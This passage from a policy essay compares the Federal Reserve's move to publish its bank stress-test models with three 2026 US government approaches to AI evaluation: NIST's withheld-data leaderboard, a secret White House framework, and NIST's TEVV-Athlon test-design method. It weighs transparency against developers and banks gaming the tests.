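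This is mildly reassuring, but two year-to-year changes for about 30 banks are not much data, and a slow drift could easily go undetected. The economists could also compare only the models' results, and very different models can project the same loss. The biggest limitation is that the banks could not read the Fed's full models in those years, so the findings are equally consistent with secrecy preventing copying and with banks not wanting to copy.

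### The Fed publishes its models

Trade groups for the big banks sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 for more transparency and a say in the stress test rules, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report by 鲍 (Bao). In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) released its stress test models for public comment and proposed more disclosure in future.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, thought the change was overdue. In a statement carried by ABA Banking Journal (2025), she criticized the test for its limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and lack of a meaningful way to appeal. She also said that regulated firms should have clear rules, according to RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment* (2025). FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reported that two other governors expected public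 scrutiny to make the Fed more accountable.

The fairness argument is much stronger for bank stress tests than for a voluntary AI toolkit. A large bank can't choose a different test, and a mistake in a hidden model could force it to hold extra capital without the bank ever learning why.

Michael Barr was the only governor to vote against the proposal. A month earlier, he had compared full transparency to handing out the test in advance, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) expected banks to buy assets whose risk the models understate and to use temporary hedges that would not hold up in a real crisis. He also expected them to spend less on their own risk management, which could produce the monoculture the Fed had described in 2019.

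Barr disputed the claim that public comment makes models more accurate, arguing that banks will object to the parts of a model that overstate their losses and keep quiet about the parts that understate them. If the Fed corrects only the mistakes that banks report, its model will become steadily more lenient, even if every correction is right. The same could happen to an AI test if developers report only the errors that lower their models' scores. Outsiders with no stake in the score are therefore the most valuable reviewers, but they have less reason to do the work.

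Barr calculated that three of the revised models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. This figure measures the effect of less cautious models, not the cost of disclosure. The Fed argued that changes to a fourth model, for revenue, would largely offset the increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. He said the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much.

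Consulting the public delayed the update to banks' capital buffers. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that took account of the comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that the buffers were outdated and that the test was already stagnating. The Fed still ran the 2026 test, and the biggest banks passed, according to Law360's *Big Banks Clear Fed Stress Tests Amid Capital Rule Overhaul*. But the results would not raise the buffer of a bank that had taken on more risk. This delay may be a one-off effect of changing the system.

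Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, reported that two provisions of the Fed's final stress test framework came from public suggestions. This shows that the Fed listened to comments, but not that its loss projections became more accurate.

The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the final rules on 30 September by a 6–1 vote (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Each year the Fed will now ask for comments on its scenarios and on any major changes to its models. From 2028 it will also base each bank's buffer on the average of the bank's last two test results. If a bank's capital ratio falls by 3 percentage points in one year's test and 5 in the next, the Fed will use 4.

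Bao reports that the Fed expects the changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially altering their overall level. With averaging, however, a sudden increase in a bank's risk takes two years to count in full. Barr again cast the only dissenting vote. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, said the Fed should stop using an increasingly hollow exercise to set capital requirements. Appel would keep stress tests as a flexible way for supervisors to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks could then no longer lower their capital requirements by gaming the tests, but the Fed would need another way to set those requirements.

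The disclosure also lets economists measure copying and gaming directly. They could repeat the New York Fed's comparison on projections from before and after October 2025. They could also check whether the tested banks move into loans whose risk the published models underestimate, and whether banks just below the $100 billion threshold, which don't take the test, do the same. If only the tested banks moved, gaming would be the most likely explanation.

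### Images that only NIST can show to a model

For AI, different parts of the US government are trying three approaches at once. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses withheld test data.

An organization submits a dataset that others can't get and a task for models to perform on it. Developers submit their models. NIST runs the models on the data in a sealed-off environment and scores them all the same way. It plans to publish a leaderboard with each model's name, its scores and how uncertain they are. Taking part is voluntary, and NIST (2026) opened the programme to anyone who accepts its rules.

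NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first three tasks as quantum dots, genomics data and video events. In each task, vision language models, which handle both pictures and text, analyse images. Quantum dots are tiny structures that can trap electrons, and physicists study them partly as building blocks for quantum computers. The video task is about public safety, according to NIST's programme announcement (2026).

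The programme began with results from only one model, so there was no other model to compare it with. NIST will accept very few new tests and models in the first of four phases, but hopes to have hundreds of tasks eventually. It cautions that results on the current tasks may not carry over to new data or new tasks. A hospital, for example, couldn't learn much about how well a model reads X-rays from its high score on quantum dots.

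Keeping test data secret stops models from scoring higher by memorizing the questions, provided that the organization supplying the data has kept it off the internet and out of its own models' training data. Developers can still raise their scores by submitting many versions of a model and picking the best result. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions to a 1,000-question test, and each has a true accuracy of 70%. If their mistakes are independent, the best of the 20 will score nearly 73% on average, purely by luck. The real effect would usually be smaller because versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. NIST could reduce it further by limiting submissions or regularly changing the questions.

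Faulty questions are a bigger concern. Zhu and colleagues could read a popular airline test, which allowed them to show that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on it. Mouha and Celi could see that NIST's hash tests stopped at 65,535 bits. If one of the withheld datasets had wrong answers, a developer would see only a disappointing score and might reasonably blame the model. NIST and the organization that supplied the data would have to find the mistake themselves.

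The programme could improve baseline quality more than one might expect from a leaderboard. An organization that has good data but can't run an evaluation gets careful measurements of leading models on its own task. That is close to what a small firm needs, and more than it gets from a library of 200 ready-made tests. But for now NIST has room for only a few such organizations and will choose them partly by how easy their tests are to add.

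### The White House keeps its measures secret

On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalized a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced AI models. It did not release the document, the measures or the date when companies would start using it (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for government records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. The Trump administration still declined to hand over key documents, in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

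The administration may have good reasons to hide some of the content. If a test requires a model to break into a power company's network, publishing it could help attackers as well as developers who want their models to pass. That is a reason to withhold the tasks, but a much weaker reason to withhold the list of subjects tested or the scoring method. If the framework covered hacking but not biological weapons, for example, other testers who knew this could fill the gap.

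The Fed was never this secretive, at least once it had a regular programme. It described its scenarios and the broad workings of its models, and published each bank's results. Before it settled on its 2019 disclosures, some people it consulted asked it to give further details only to the banks. The Fed refused because its practice was not to tell banks anything about the test that it kept from the public. Sharing details only with the companies being tested would combine the main drawbacks of disclosure and secrecy, since the companies could build to the test and nobody else could criticize it. AI developers that take part in the White House framework may well learn more about the tests than the public does, if only by seeing what the testers ask their models to do.

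A secret framework also doesn't help anyone else test better. A firm that buys a chatbot can't reuse tests it has never seen, and it can't tell whether "evaluated by the US government" means a week of hostile probing or a short list of questions.

### A method for writing one's own test

NIST's other project of summer 2026, the TEVV-Athlon framework, is a method that organizations can use to design their own tests, with no common questions. NIST published it as a draft in August. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the framework with "one-size-fits-all tests".

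NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method that starts from what the organization wants to find out. The method produces a set of "Events" and "Tools" that test the system and produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. The draft includes a worked example and practical guidance, and NIST intends the method to suit systems ranging from simple statistical models to agents.

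Suppose a clinic wants to be sure that its appointment chatbot doesn't delay urgent care. The concept it cares about is safety, and one block might be how the chatbot responds to warning signs such as chest pain. For an event, nurses could pose as patients and describe their symptoms in their own words. A tool could be a form on which a doctor records whether the chatbot told each "patient" to get help quickly enough. The clinic would then have evidence about its own patients' problems, which no general question set could provide.

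A shared method should cause less homogenization than shared questions. In the ten-firm example, each firm's own test caught the flaw half the time. If better guidance raised that to 60%, an average of four firms would miss the flaw instead of five, and the chance that all ten missed it would fall from about 0.1% to 0.01% (0.4¹⁰). This again assumes that firms miss the flaw independently of each other, which is too optimistic when they follow the same guidance.

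A firm that receives only guidance still has to build the test itself. In the earlier example, a test that cost $100,000 to build was worthwhile only for firms with more than 5,000 customers. If good guidance saved a fifth of that cost, the threshold would fall to 4,000 customers, whereas a kit that needs only $5,000 of staff time would lower it to 250. Guidance alone is therefore likely to help firms that already do some testing more than firms that do none.

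Who writes the test also matters. A buyer gets many of the benefits of withheld data if it designs its own test and doesn't show it to the vendor. If the vendor designs the test, it can choose tasks it knows its product will pass, much as health-record companies could when they planned their own real-world tests.

### What a government gives up with each approach

The table compares the three approaches with an open library such as Inspect Evals.

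| Approach | Baseline quality | Comparability | Resistance to teaching to the test | Outsiders' ability to find faults in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open library | Ready-made tests for anyone | Good if firms use the same settings | Weak | Good |
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Helps the few organizations whose data NIST accepts | Good | Strong, if NIST limits repeated tries | Poor for questions and answers, better for scoring |
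| White House framework | No help to firms outside it | None for the public, without published scores | Unclear; depends on what developers learn | Almost none |
| TEVV-Athlon | Guidance for anyone willing to do the work | Poor | Strong if the buyer writes the test, weak if the vendor does | Good for the method; each firm decides whether to publish its test |

The entries for the three federal projects are mostly predictions, because the oldest project is less than five months old and none has published anything like the record for banks.

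Secrecy also doesn't remove the danger of relying on a single test. While the Fed's models were hidden, all the large banks' capital still depended partly on them. If the models underestimated losses on office buildings, every bank with many office loans would have held too little capital, even if no bank had copied the models. Similarly, a withheld NIST dataset with no pictures taken at night would leave every model on the leaderboard untested on night images. Secrecy reduces how much banks and AI developers deliberately adapt to a test's gaps, but the gaps remain, and fewer people can point them out.

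A government can publish its rule for choosing test questions but keep the chosen questions secret. For example, it could announce that it picks test drugs at random from the full drug-code database without naming the drugs. The made-up portfolios the Fed published in 2019 were another partial solution, since they let outsiders study how its models behaved without seeing every equation.

Governments can also publish old test questions. If NIST replaced a quarter of a dataset's questions each year and published the ones it removed, outsiders could check the answers for mistakes. If they found that 30% of those answers were wrong, NIST would have good reason to recheck the rest. Developers could train on the published questions, but this would raise their scores only to the extent that the new questions were similar to the old ones.

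Some organizations will give NIST data only because NIST promises not to release it, so old questions from those datasets would have to stay secret. A few independent experts could instead inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement. They would find fewer faults than the public might, but a government that starts this way can still publish later. As Barr pointed out about the Fed's models, details can't be made secret again once they are published.
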